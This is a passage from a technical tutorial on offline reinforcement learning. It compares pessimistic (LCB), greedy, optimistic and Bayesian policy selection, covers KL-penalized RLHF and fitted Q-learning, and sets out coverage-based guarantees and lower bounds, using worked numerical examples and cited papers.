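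The cap is necessary because the proof uses the ordinary empirical Bernstein inequality. Jin and colleagues argue that capping introduces bias, so the guarantee may no longer depend only on how well the log covers the best policy.

Using the observed variance can also lead the method to choose a policy about which the log has no information. A policy that avoids every logged action has no matching records, so its estimate and observed variance are both zero, and it scores 0 whatever λ is. If λ is so large that every policy with matching records scores below 0, the method chooses the policy that avoids the data. Swaminathan and Joachims warn against this and suggest checking that the logging policy scores better than such a policy. Jin and colleagues' method does not have this problem because its penalty also counts the propensities of actions that do not appear.

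Swaminathan and Joachims also observed that a more random logging policy does not always help, because the benefit depends on how well it explores the actions with good outcomes. Later work expressed this idea through C*.

### Setting the penalty

The penalties in the proofs are often too large to use. For problems with several states, Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(2000 ln(2Sk/δ)/n(s,a)), which is above 1.2 even for an action with 9,900 records. In the running example, the theory of Jin and colleagues requires β to be about 65. This guarantees a suboptimality of at most 1.3, but suboptimality can't exceed 1 anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which means learning a policy with each candidate β on part of the log, then using the rest to estimate and compare the policies' values.

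The table shows the effect of multiplying the running example's LCB penalties of 0.02 and 0.62 by a constant in two possible worlds. In the first, the usual action is best. In the second, one alternative has a true mean of 0.70 and the other nine still have 0.40.

| Share of full penalty | Usual action best: chance of a wrong switch | Average loss | One alternative at 0.70: chance of choosing it | Average loss |
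|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 84% | 0.10 | 64% | 0.11 |
| One quarter | 43% | 0.05 | 57% | 0.11 |
| One half | 2% | 0.002 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Full | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.18 |

Half the full penalty prevents nearly all the wrong switches, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. But it has no guarantee, because the formula's bound on the failure probability is then above 1. No penalty setting does well in both worlds, and ten records of each alternative are too few to show reliably which world the analyst is in.

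### When the intervals are wrong

The proof assumes that the intervals contain the true means, and the penalty accounts only for random error. If confounding biases an action's average, more records will shrink the penalty but not the bias. The LCB rule can then rely on a narrow interval that misses the true mean of the most common action.

Shortcuts in calculating the intervals can also cause trouble. Suppose an analyst scores each action by its average minus 2.6 estimated standard errors, a common formula for a 99% interval. An alternative with 10 successes out of 10 has an estimated standard error of zero, so it scores 1. With 9 successes, it would still score about 0.64 and beat the usual action. The Hoeffding penalty avoids this by using the range of possible rewards instead of the observed variance.

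### Good actions with few records

When one alternative has a true mean of 0.70, the full LCB rule keeps the usual action and loses 0.18 successes per decision, or 1,800 per 10,000. This is consistent with the guarantee because the best action now has only 10 records, so C* is 1,000 and the bound of 2b(a*) is 1.24, which is larger than any possible loss. The rule still guarantees a choice nearly as good as the usual action.

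If the better alternative's average stayed at 0.70, it would need about 112 records to overtake the usual action. At a propensity of 0.001, that would take a log of about 112,000 records. If the system starts following the LCB policy without exploring, it will collect no more records of the better alternative, so later logs will not correct the mistake.

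## When does greedy selection do as well or better?

The LCB rule does well when the best action has many records. If the best action is just as likely to have few, the case for the rule's pessimism is weaker. On some logs, greedy selection or even deliberate optimism loses less reward.

### Three rules with similar worst cases

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a problem with one state, k actions and a fixed number of records for each action. They compare rules that choose the action with the highest

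μ̂(a) + α/√n(a)

A negative α gives the LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favors actions with few records. Online learners often use optimism because trying an uncertain action produces data about it. An offline learner has a fixed log and can't collect new data, so optimism seems like a strange choice.

In this setting, each confidence interval has a half-width of β/√n(a), where β = √(2 ln(k/δ)). Let n_min be the count of the rarest action. If every interval contains its true mean, then every average is within β/√n_min of its true mean. For any α between −β and β, the adjustment changes each score by at most another β/√n_min. Every score is therefore within 2β/√n_min of the true mean, and the action with the highest score is at most 4β/√n_min worse than the best action.

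Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a loss below a constant times 1/√n_min on every problem with the same counts. The rarest action might be slightly better or worse than the others, and n_min records are too few to tell which. The LCB, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all worst-case optimal, up to a logarithmic factor.

Rules with similar worst cases can behave very differently on a given problem. The table shows each rule's average loss per decision in the running example as the success rate of the tenth alternative varies and everything else stays the same. The optimistic rule uses the earlier LCB penalties of 0.02 and 0.62 as bonuses.

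| Success rate of the tenth alternative | LCB | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The LCB rule always keeps the usual action. The optimistic rule always chooses an alternative, because even one that failed all ten times it was tried scores 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the usual action.

### Why no rule is best on every problem

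Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can keep its loss within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem, even when it is compared only with rules that are worst-case optimal up to a constant. In online learning, some algorithms do meet a similar standard as data accumulate.

For example, suppose two actions, A and B, each have 100 records with normal noise of variance 1, and their true means differ by 0.2. The greedy rule chooses the worse action 7.9% of the time. A rule that adds 0.2 to A's estimated mean chooses wrongly 0.23% of the time if A is better, but 50% of the time if B is better. Adding 0.2 to B's estimate instead reverses these two error rates.

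A single rule would be nearly optimal on both problems only if it did about as well on each as the biased rule that favors the better action. According to the proof, the greedy rule is the best compromise between the two problems, yet it picks the wrong action about 34 times as often as that biased rule. With 1,000 records of each action and a head start of 0.063, the same number of standard errors as before, it does so about 2,000 times as often. But its chance of error is then only about 4 in a million, so the loss can be negligible even when the ratio is huge.

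### Simulations with 100 actions

Xiao and colleagues simulated four kinds of log with 100 actions. The best action had a true mean reward of 1, the mean fell by 0.01 with each later action, and rewards had normal noise with variance 1. They averaged results over 500 runs.

| How the logging policy chose | Rule with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Best action in 30% of records, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
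| Tenth-best action in 30% of records, the rest spread evenly | LCB |
| Best action very rarely, the rest spread evenly | Optimistic |
| Ten best actions very rarely, the rest spread evenly | Optimistic |

With 10,000 records, the log in the first row would contain 3,000 records of the best action and about 71 of each other action. The log in the third row would contain one record of the best action and about 101 of each other action. Optimistic selection therefore did better when the logging policy had nearly ignored the best actions while trying all the bad ones. A competent decision maker is unlikely to produce such a log. Missing the best action also need not reduce the reward much in the third row, since the runner-up was only 0.01 worse.

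The greedy rule did not do best on any of the four logs, and the upper bounds on each rule's loss help explain why. The LCB bound is small if at least one good action has many records. The optimistic bound is small if every action worse than some good action has many records, so that none of them gets a large bonus. The greedy bound is small only if both a good action and every action worse than it have many records, and then the other two rules also do well.

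The number of actions also affects which rule does best. With two actions, the LCB and optimistic rules were each best on half of the problems. For larger problems, Xiao and colleagues spread the true means between about 0.25 and 0.75 and randomly selected half or a quarter of the actions to have 100 records each. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which the LCB rule was best quickly approached 100%.

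This happens because a large random group of well-logged actions almost always includes a good one. The LCB rule's upper bound is worse than the optimistic rule's only if the well-logged actions are exactly the worst ones. If half of the actions are well logged, the chance of this is 1 in 6 with four actions and 1 in 252 with ten. The advantage therefore doesn't require a competent logging policy. However, counting the problems on which each rule does better doesn't measure how much it loses on the others.

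### A criterion that favors pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then give an argument for pessimism. They divide a rule's loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty, measured as the average error in estimating the best action's value when the estimator already knows which action is best. This error is roughly proportional to 1/√n(a*), where a* is the best action. For a given number of actions, the LCB rule's ratio of loss to difficulty is at most a constant times √(ln N), where N is the total number of records. The ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit.

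The proof uses two actions whose true means differ by 0.1, with a single record of the worse one. The greedy rule chooses the worse action at least 46% of the time, so its average loss is at least 0.046 however many records the better action has. The typical error in the better action's average is 0.08 with 100 records and 0.0008 with a million. This error is the measure of difficulty, so the ratio of loss to difficulty rises from about 0.6 to about 58.

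This criterion gives less weight to the LCB rule's worst mistakes because they happen when the best action has few records, which makes the problem count as difficult. In the running example, the LCB rule loses 0.38 if one alternative succeeds 90% of the time, about 5 times the typical error in that alternative's average. The greedy rule loses only 0.10 if the usual action is best, but that is about 25 times the typical error in the usual action's average, even though a lost success matters equally in both cases. Xiao and colleagues say the result characterizes when pessimism helps, namely when the log contains enough information to predict the best action's value.

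### How likely is the usual action to be best?

These results are consistent with the earlier failures of greedy selection. The worst case for fixed counts includes problems where the best action is one of the rarest. In the earlier failures, the best action makes up most of the log, which helps the LCB rule much more than the greedy one.

A nearly deterministic log from a competent decision maker usually resembles those failure cases. Whether pessimism is better therefore depends on how likely the decision maker is to have missed a better action, and on how much better that action might be. In the running example, if a better alternative would succeed 70% of the time, greedy selection has a lower average loss than the full LCB rule only if the chance that such an alternative exists is above about 57%. If the alternative would succeed 90% of the time, the threshold is about 22%.

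For a system that people have tuned for years, both probabilities are probably below these thresholds. The probabilities could be higher for a new system that follows untested, hand-written rules.

### Averaging over a prior

An analyst who can assign such probabilities can do better than either rule. Suppose there is an even chance that all ten alternatives succeed 40% of the time, or that one of them, chosen at random, succeeds 70% of the time. In the log, one alternative has 7 successes out of 10 and the others have 4 each. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the leading alternative is the one with the 70% success rate is about 36%. Its expected success rate is then 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.30 ≈ 0.51, which is below the usual action's 0.52, so the analyst should keep the usual action.

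With 8 successes, the probability rises to 66% and the expected success rate to 0.60, so the analyst should switch. If the prior chance of a good alternative were 10% instead of 50%, the analyst would need 9 successes to justify switching. With the 50% prior, a rule that switches only at 8 or more successes loses 0.07 on average, compared with 0.09 for the full LCB rule and 0.10 for greedy selection on the raw averages.

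Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*. For any log, the best choice on average is the action with the highest posterior mean (its expected true mean given the log). This also holds when averaged over all possible logs, so no other rule that uses the same data has a lower average suboptimality under the prior. The result requires no minimum propensity. The posterior mean already shrinks noisy estimates, so an additional penalty would count the same uncertainty twice.

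This greedy rule compares posterior means instead of raw averages, so the overestimate in the earlier three-part formula averages to zero. That leaves the error in the best action's estimate. Aouali and colleagues therefore bound the average suboptimality by a multiple of the posterior standard deviation of the best action alone. The LCB guarantee is similar, but it holds for each problem separately and needs no prior.

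An average may not be the right measure if a large loss would be unacceptable. Someone who wants a limit on the loss that holds with high probability may prefer pessimism, even when the prior is correct.

### Experiments with a shared prior

When there are thousands of actions, many have no records. If each action had a separate prior, the logged data would not change the estimates for those actions. Aouali and colleagues instead assume that the actions share underlying factors. For example, a film's expected rating might depend on how much it belongs to each of several genres. A record of one action then provides information about similar actions.

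In simulations with 100 and 1,000 actions, this method earned more reward than a Bayesian method without shared factors, a standard reward model and three methods based on inverse propensity weighting. Its advantage grew with more actions and fewer records. In a separate comparison with 1,000 records and up to 100,000 actions, its advantage over the Bayesian method without shared factors also grew with the number of actions.

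The simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumed, which gave the method an advantage. Another test did not build in that structure and used films and users from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. The method still did best, although the rewards were simulated from a model fitted to the ratings.

These experiments do not show whether greedy selection beats pessimism, because none of the competing methods was pessimistic. They also did not test nearly deterministic logs, since the logging policy was uniform in the main tests and chose at random half the time in the others. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) develops both the Bayesian method and pessimism, which it combines with regularization to handle the high variance of importance weights.

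### If the prior is wrong

Aouali and colleagues name the assumption of a correct prior as their main limitation. Their analysis shows how much a wrong one can matter. For a single action, the bound on the estimate's error grows by

(|m − μ| / τ) × posterior standard deviation

Here m and τ are the prior's mean and standard deviation, and μ is the action's true mean. The prior therefore does the most harm when m is far from μ and τ is small. More records shrink the posterior standard deviation, but a nearly deterministic log has few records of the actions for which more data is needed.

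Suppose an analyst in the running example is too hopeful about new options and gives each alternative a prior mean of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if an alternative failed ten times out of ten, its estimate would fall only to 0.54, still above the usual action's 0.52. The analyst would always switch and lose 0.12 per decision, which is worse than greedy selection on the raw averages.

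A prior can also be too skeptical. With a prior mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation, an alternative with 9 successes out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.49, so the analyst keeps the usual action. If the alternative truly succeeds 90% of the time, the analyst loses 0.38 per decision, the same loss as with the LCB rule. But at that success rate, the alternative would need only about 18 records for its estimate to overtake the usual action's.

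### Language models tuned on human preferences

Developers often tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state and the model's response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then tune the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. If they collect all the comparisons beforehand, this is offline policy learning from preferences instead of rewards.

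The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response a to response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

where r is the true reward. The comparisons therefore carry information only about differences between rewards. A response whose reward is 1 lower than its rival's still wins 27% of the time. If the log contains only one comparison between them and the worse response wins, the best-fitting model gives it the largest advantage that the model allows.

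Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that greedy selection can fail when the log rarely compares some actions. In their four-action example, one pair of actions appears in only one comparison. The greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 however many comparisons the log contains, while a pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

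The pessimistic method considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them. Comparisons only give information about differences in reward, so Zhu and colleagues measure each policy's value relative to a reference point. They suggest using the most common kind of response in the data as that point, because the log then covers more of the differences that matter.

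Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) also use a pessimistic policy in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that language models have so many possible responses that the logged ones may not cover what the best policy would produce. Their method also tries to improve the data by selecting the most informative comparisons to label and the most suitable people to label them.

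### How a penalty limits the coverage ratio

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the language model before this stage of tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as pessimism because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that plain reward estimates are enough with this penalty.

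The penalized objective is

average reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(η r(s,a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(η r(s,a)) over the reference policy's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both exp(η r(s,a)) and Z(s) lie between 1 and exp(η). It follows that

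exp(−η) ≤ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ≤ exp(η)

The same limits apply when an estimate between 0 and 1 replaces the true reward. If the reference policy also produced the log, they limit the coverage ratio from earlier, so an estimate that is too high by chance cannot raise that ratio above exp(η). Without the penalty, the greedy policy could put all its probability on a response that almost never appears in the log.

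Wu and colleagues call their method greedy because it uses the estimates without a bonus or penalty for uncertainty, but the resulting policy still randomizes its choices. The table shows the method applied to the running example, with the logging policy as the reference. One alternative has 7 successes out of 10, and the other nine have 4 each.

| η | Upper limit on the ratio | Probability of the lucky alternative |
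|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.036 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.89 |

A strong penalty for departing from the logging policy keeps an action that looked good by chance about as rare as it was in the log. As the penalty weakens, the learned policy approaches ordinary greedy selection.

The penalty also makes learning faster. An ordinary greedy policy switches completely when one estimate overtakes another, whereas the penalized policy changes gradually. Its loss depends on the square of the estimation error, so halving the target loss requires about twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

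6η exp(2η + 1) × C × ln(M/δ) / ε

Here M is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. C measures how well the log covers pairs of responses from the reference policy, and is 1 if the logged pairs match that policy exactly. The factor 6η exp(2η + 1) is about 120 when η is 1 but about 80 billion when η is 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong.

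Wu and colleagues proved the offline result but did not test it in experiments. They tested the method only in online simulations with six actions and η = 1, where plain estimates did almost as well as optimistic ones.

The result is consistent with the failure that Zhu and colleagues found, because their greedy policy has no penalty to keep it near a reference policy. But the penalty can also make the policy rarely take a good action. If one alternative in the running example truly succeeded 90% of the time, the best penalized policy with η = 1 would take it in only about 0.15% of decisions. Wu and colleagues measure suboptimality against the best penalized policy, so their guarantee excludes the reward lost by staying close to the reference.

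## What changes when each decision affects the next?

So far, the action has not affected the next state. But in the sepsis records, each dose of fluid affects the patient's condition at the next decision, four hours later. Errors in one estimate can then spread to the estimates for earlier decisions, and a rarely logged action can lead to states that seldom appear in the log.

### Values that look ahead

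Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes. Taking action a in state s gives a reward with mean μ(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Both μ and P depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects rewards or transitions.

If decisions continue indefinitely, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 keeps the total reward finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the number of steps is fixed, γ can be 1.

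The action-value function Q_π(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. For the best policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = μ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)

In each state, the best policy takes the action with the highest Q*(s,a).

A policy now also influences which states occur. Its occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

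d_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a, under π)

The value of a policy is the sum of d_π(s,a) μ(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Single-policy concentrability extends naturally to occupancies. If d* is the best policy's occupancy and d_log(s,a) is the share of the log's records with state s and action a, then

C* = maxₛ,ₐ d*(s,a) / d_log(s,a)

### Rare actions and unseen states

For example, a log might contain 10,000 trajectories, each a complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. The first decision has the running example's propensities, and one of the ten alternatives is the only action that leads to a particular state. Only about 10 trajectories enter that state. If the logging policy takes its usual action there 99% of the time and splits the rest evenly among ten alternatives, the log contains about 10 records of the usual action in that state and, on average, 0.01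 records of each alternative.

If the alternative leads to one of 20 states with equal probability, there is a 60% chance that none of those ten trajectories reaches a given state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the logging policy never visits a state that the best policy would visit, no algorithm can reliably improve on the logging policy there.

If the best policy starts with the rare alternative, C* is at least 1,000, even if the logging policy chooses optimally at every later step. If the best policy takes two rare actions in a row and the second state can be reached only through the first action, C* is at least a million. But if every first action leads to the same second state, the two propensities don't multiply, because all 10,000 trajectories reach that state.

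Rare deviations can also add up. Suppose the logging policy takes the best action 99% of the time but cannot return to the best policy's path after a single deviation. After 100 steps, 37% of its trajectories are still on that path, so the coverage ratio for that step is 2.7. After 500 steps, fewer than 1% are still on it, and the ratio is about 152. A log from a near-expert can therefore have poor coverage of the late stages of a long task.

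### How fitted Q-learning spreads overestimates

Fitted Q-learning, also called fitted Q-iteration, applies the Bellman equation to logged data. Each record now contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

1. Set every estimate Q̂(s,a) to zero.
2. For each record, compute a target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′,a′).
3. Replace each Q̂(s,a) with the average target over the n(s,a) records of that pair. If there are too many states for a table, fit a model to the targets instead.
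4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest estimate.

The first round produces the ordinary average rewards. The second adds the best estimate one step ahead, the third extends this to two steps ahead, and so on.

Step 2 takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so the winner's curse affects the targets as well as the final choice. An average that is too high by chance in one state raises the targets for every action that leads there. Averaging over many next states doesn't remove this error, because the maximum tends to be too high in each of them.

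To see how much this matters, suppose the running example repeats five times in a row with γ = 1. Each step has the same counts as before, with fresh, independent rewards. Every action leads to the same next state. Fitted Q-learning in effect works backward from the last step:

| Steps left | Average estimate of the best total | True best total | True total of the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
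| 1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 2.10 |

The analyst expects 3.22 successes per trajectory but gets 2.10. The average loss is 2.60 − 2.10 = 0.50 successes, five times the one-step loss. The chance of choosing correctly at all five steps is about 1 in 9,000.

In this example, the inflated targets raise all eleven estimates at the previous step equally, so they don't change any decision. They can change a decision if the actions lead to different states. Suppose a first decision offers two actions, left and right, each with 10,000 records and no immediate reward. Left leads to a state with a single action that succeeds 62% of the time. Right leads to the running example, where the best action succeeds 52% of the time.

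Going left is better by 0.10. But if any alternative on the right has 7 or more successes in its 10 trials, fitted Q-learning estimates the right side at 0.70 or more, and its policy goes right. That happens 43% of the time. The policy then takes the overrated alternative, which succeeds 40% of the time, so the average loss is 0.43 × 0.22 ≈ 0.09. The 10,000 records of going right don't prevent this mistake, because they all share the same wrong target. A penalty based only on the first decision's counts would not prevent it either.

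Errors can also repeat when a state recurs. Suppose the running example returns to its one state forever, with γ = 0.99, and the greedy policy is learned from a single log of 10,000 records. The policy makes the same choice at every step. There is an 84% chance that this choice loses 0.12 per step, for a discounted total of 12, and a 16% chance that it loses nothing. The average loss is about 10, out of a best possible total of 52.

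### Estimates for actions the log never took

As with one-step decisions, a neural network extrapolates to actions that have no records. In fitted Q-learning, step 2 may select one of these actions. The log has no record of that action to correct its estimate, but the targets for other records still use the estimate.

Suppose the network's estimate for some unlogged action is always 10% higher than its estimate for the best logged one. With γ = 0.99, each round multiplies the future part of the target by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089. Because this factor is greater than 1, the estimates grow without limit even though the rewards are bounded. After 50 rounds, the factor compounds to about 71.

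*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this kind of mistake extrapolation error. It points out that the methods of the time chose actions by their estimated value without considering how accurate the estimates were. Its remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second model to generate actions that are likely in the log and considers only those. BCQ gives the highest priority to staying close to logged actions, because estimates of future states may be arbitrarily poor without the relevant records.

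Besides noise and extrapolation, errors can arise because the model cannot represent its training targets, even if it can represent the true action values. Che (2025) explains this problem in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning. More data reduces errors from noise but not errors of this kind. Both kinds can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Trajectory weights multiply

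Inverse propensity weighting avoids these targets by using the rewards of whole trajectories. Each trajectory's weight is the product of its one-step weights:

weight = [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)]

Here H is the number of steps. In the five-step example, a policy that always takes the usual action gives matching trajectories a weight of (1/0.99)⁵ ≈ 1.05, so it is easy to evaluate. A policy that takes one particular alternative at every step gives matching trajectories a weight of 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵. The log has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of containing at least one such trajectory. If it contains none, the estimate is zero.

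The problem can occur even when no action is very rare. If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, the weight for any fixed sequence of actions is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Occupancy ratios can be much smaller because they compare how often each policy reaches a state-action pair, by any route. In the five-step example, every trajectory reaches every state, so the ratio for an alternative is only 1,000. Fitted Q-learning benefits similarly because it can combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another, and so learn a sequence of actions that no single trajectory contains. But this works only if the state records everything relevant about the past.

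### Pessimistic value iteration

In the left-or-right example, the rule needs to apply caution inside the targets as well as in the final choice. Pessimistic value iteration does this. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyze, the rewards are known and the log consists of independent transitions. The method first estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, writing P̂(s′|s,a) for the share of records of (s,a) that led to s′. It then repeats the update

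Q̂(s,a) = max{μ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) − b(s,a), 0}

where V̂(s′) is the highest estimate in state s′ from the previous round and b(s,a) is a penalty that shrinks as the count grows. Once the estimates settle, the policy takes the action with the highest one.

If rewards are unknown, the penalty must also account for their noise. In the left-or-right example, subtracting the LCB penalties from earlier would lower the right side's estimated value from 0.64 to about 0.50. The left side's value would be about 0.60, so the policy would go left. In the five-step example, the same penalties would lead the policy to take the usual action at every step and lose nothing.

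The guarantee extends the one-step LCB proof. Suppose every penalty covers the error in its update. The pessimistic estimate V̂(s) is then no higher than the true value of following the learned policy from s. Let V*(s) be the best possible value from s, and let a* be the best action there. Allowing for the error and the penalty gives

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s,a*) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a*) [V*(s′) − V̂(s′)]

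The same inequality applies to each next state. Applying it repeatedly along the best policy's path gives

suboptimality ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] Σₛ,ₐ d*(s,a) b(s,a)

Penalties on pairs that the best policy never visits have a weight of zero, so poor coverage of them does no harm.

A rough calculation connects this bound to C*. Future values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so a Hoeffding-style penalty is about 1/[(1 − γ)√n(s,a)], ignoring logarithms. The count n(s,a) is about N d_log(s,a), which is at least N d*(s,a)/C*. The best policy has at most one state-action pair for each of the S states, so substituting and summing over those pairs gives a bound proportional to √(SC*/N)/(1 − γ)². The number of records needed for a suboptimality of ε is therefore roughly proportional to SC*/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²].

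A better penalty reduces the fourth power to a third. It uses the variance of V̂ across the logged next states, so it is smaller when those states are about equally good. It also includes a term proportional to 1/n(s,a), which keeps the penalty large when a few records happen to agree. With this penalty, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability the suboptimality is at most ε if the number of records is at least a constant times

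S C* log(NS/[(1 − γ)δ]) / [(1 − γ)³ ε²]

They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. As with the LCB rule, the analyst doesn't need to know C*.

Suppose there are 100 states, C* = 1.01, γ = 0.9 and the acceptable loss is 5% of the largest possible total. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula gives about 400,000 records, or about 4 million if γ = 0.99. If the best policy needed an action with a propensity of 0.001, C* would be about 1,000 and the 400,000 would rise to 400 million.

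These record counts are large, but they can be much smaller than the number of quantities in the model. With 10,000 states and eleven actions, the model has 1.1 billion transition probabilities, while the formula gives about 40 million records for γ = 0.9 and C* = 1.01. The method can therefore learn a good policy from a log too small to estimate the whole model accurately.

### Good coverage may not be enough

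The guarantee depends on the number of states, so it can't be used for problems with images, text or detailed medical histories. Analysts handle these by restricting the estimates to a set of candidate functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape. They usually require at least realizability, which means that the set contains the true action-value function. Good coverage and realizability are typically enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data in ordinary prediction, but not in sequential problems.

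Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, construct problems with two actions and only two candidate functions. For every policy, one of these functions gives the true action values. All-policy concentrability is at most 16. Even so, to avoid a large loss, any algorithm needs a number of records at least proportional to the cube root of the number of states. A problem with a thousand times as many states can therefore need ten times as many records, even though the candidate functions and the coverage are no worse.

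The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The log contains states that no policy could reach, and the learner can't identify them. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include records of it on a shelf it could never reach. Such records create misleading patterns, even though they look like evidence about the task.

A second result covers logs that come from running actual policies, so that every state in the log is reachable. The number of records must then be at least proportional to the smallest of three quantities:

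S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ))

where C is the bound on all-policy concentrability. Because the smallest one counts, the result is only a strong barrier if all three are large. At C = 64, the second quantity is 4, but at C = 640 it is about a million.

Whether learning is feasible depends on the combination of candidate functions, coverage and data collection. The table lists some of the cases Che collects. "Yes" means that some algorithm needs an amount of data that grows at most polynomially with the number of features, actions and steps, and doesn't depend on the number of states. In the rows where the data cover only one policy, the aim is to do as well as that policy.

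| What the candidate functions can represent | What the log covers | Form of the log | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values of every policy | Every direction of the features | Separate transitions | No |
| True values of every policy | Every policy | Separate transitions | No |
| True values of every policy | Every policy | Complete trajectories | Yes |
| Every target that the updates can produce | Every policy | Separate transitions | Yes |
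| Rewards and transition probabilities, as linear functions | One policy | Complete trajectories | Yes |
| True values of one policy only | One policy | Complete trajectories | No |

Complete trajectories help because the learner can add up several observed rewards before it relies on an estimate. But a "feasible" case may still require an impractical amount of data. For the third row, with linear functions, the required number of trajectories is proportional to C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², where d is the number of features. With C = 10, H = 5 steps, d = 10 features and ε = 0.5, that is about 31 trillion trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

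Adding functions to the set of candidates can break Bellman completeness, the condition in the fourth row, because the new functions may produce targets that fall outside the enlarged set. A larger neural network is therefore not automatically safer.

### Information that the targets cancel out

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, shows that using estimates of future values in the targets can cause failure even when there is no noise. Suppose the action value is θ times a single feature, with θ unknown and γ = 0.9. A record has a feature of 0.9, a reward of 0 and a next state whose feature is 1. The Bellman equation becomes

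0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 × θ

which is true for every θ. The learner knows the reward and the next state exactly but has learned nothing about the action's value.

Zanette builds this effect into problems where the first choice is between a safe action worth 0.5 and a continuous range of other actions. In one version, the best action in that range is worth 1, and in the second, every action in it is worth 0. The two versions differ only in the rewards for a tiny region of actions, whose location varies from problem to problem. If the log misses that region, both versions produce the same data, so no rule can avoid a substantial loss in both.

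With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and eleven features, the log must contain at least about 1.3 million different state-action pairs, even if it gives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each. This lower bound grows exponentially with the number of features. An online learner needs only as many experiments as there are features, because it can use the first few transitions to choose where to experiment next.

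This result holds even if someone who knows the whole family of problems chooses which pairs to log. But Foster and colleagues note that no log in these examples has finite concentrability, so the failure still comes from poor coverage in the usual sense. Their own examples are more troubling because learning fails even though the usual measure of coverage looks good.

### When the logging policy depends on hidden history

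The logging policy may also use past information that the recorded state leaves out. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves that evaluating even one known policy can then be exponentially hard.

In the example, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical to the analyst. The agent can continue in its current lane or take one of two other actions, called gates, each of which moves it to a particular lane. The two possible environments differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The policy under evaluation always continues, and its value is 0.25 in one environment and 0.75 in the other.

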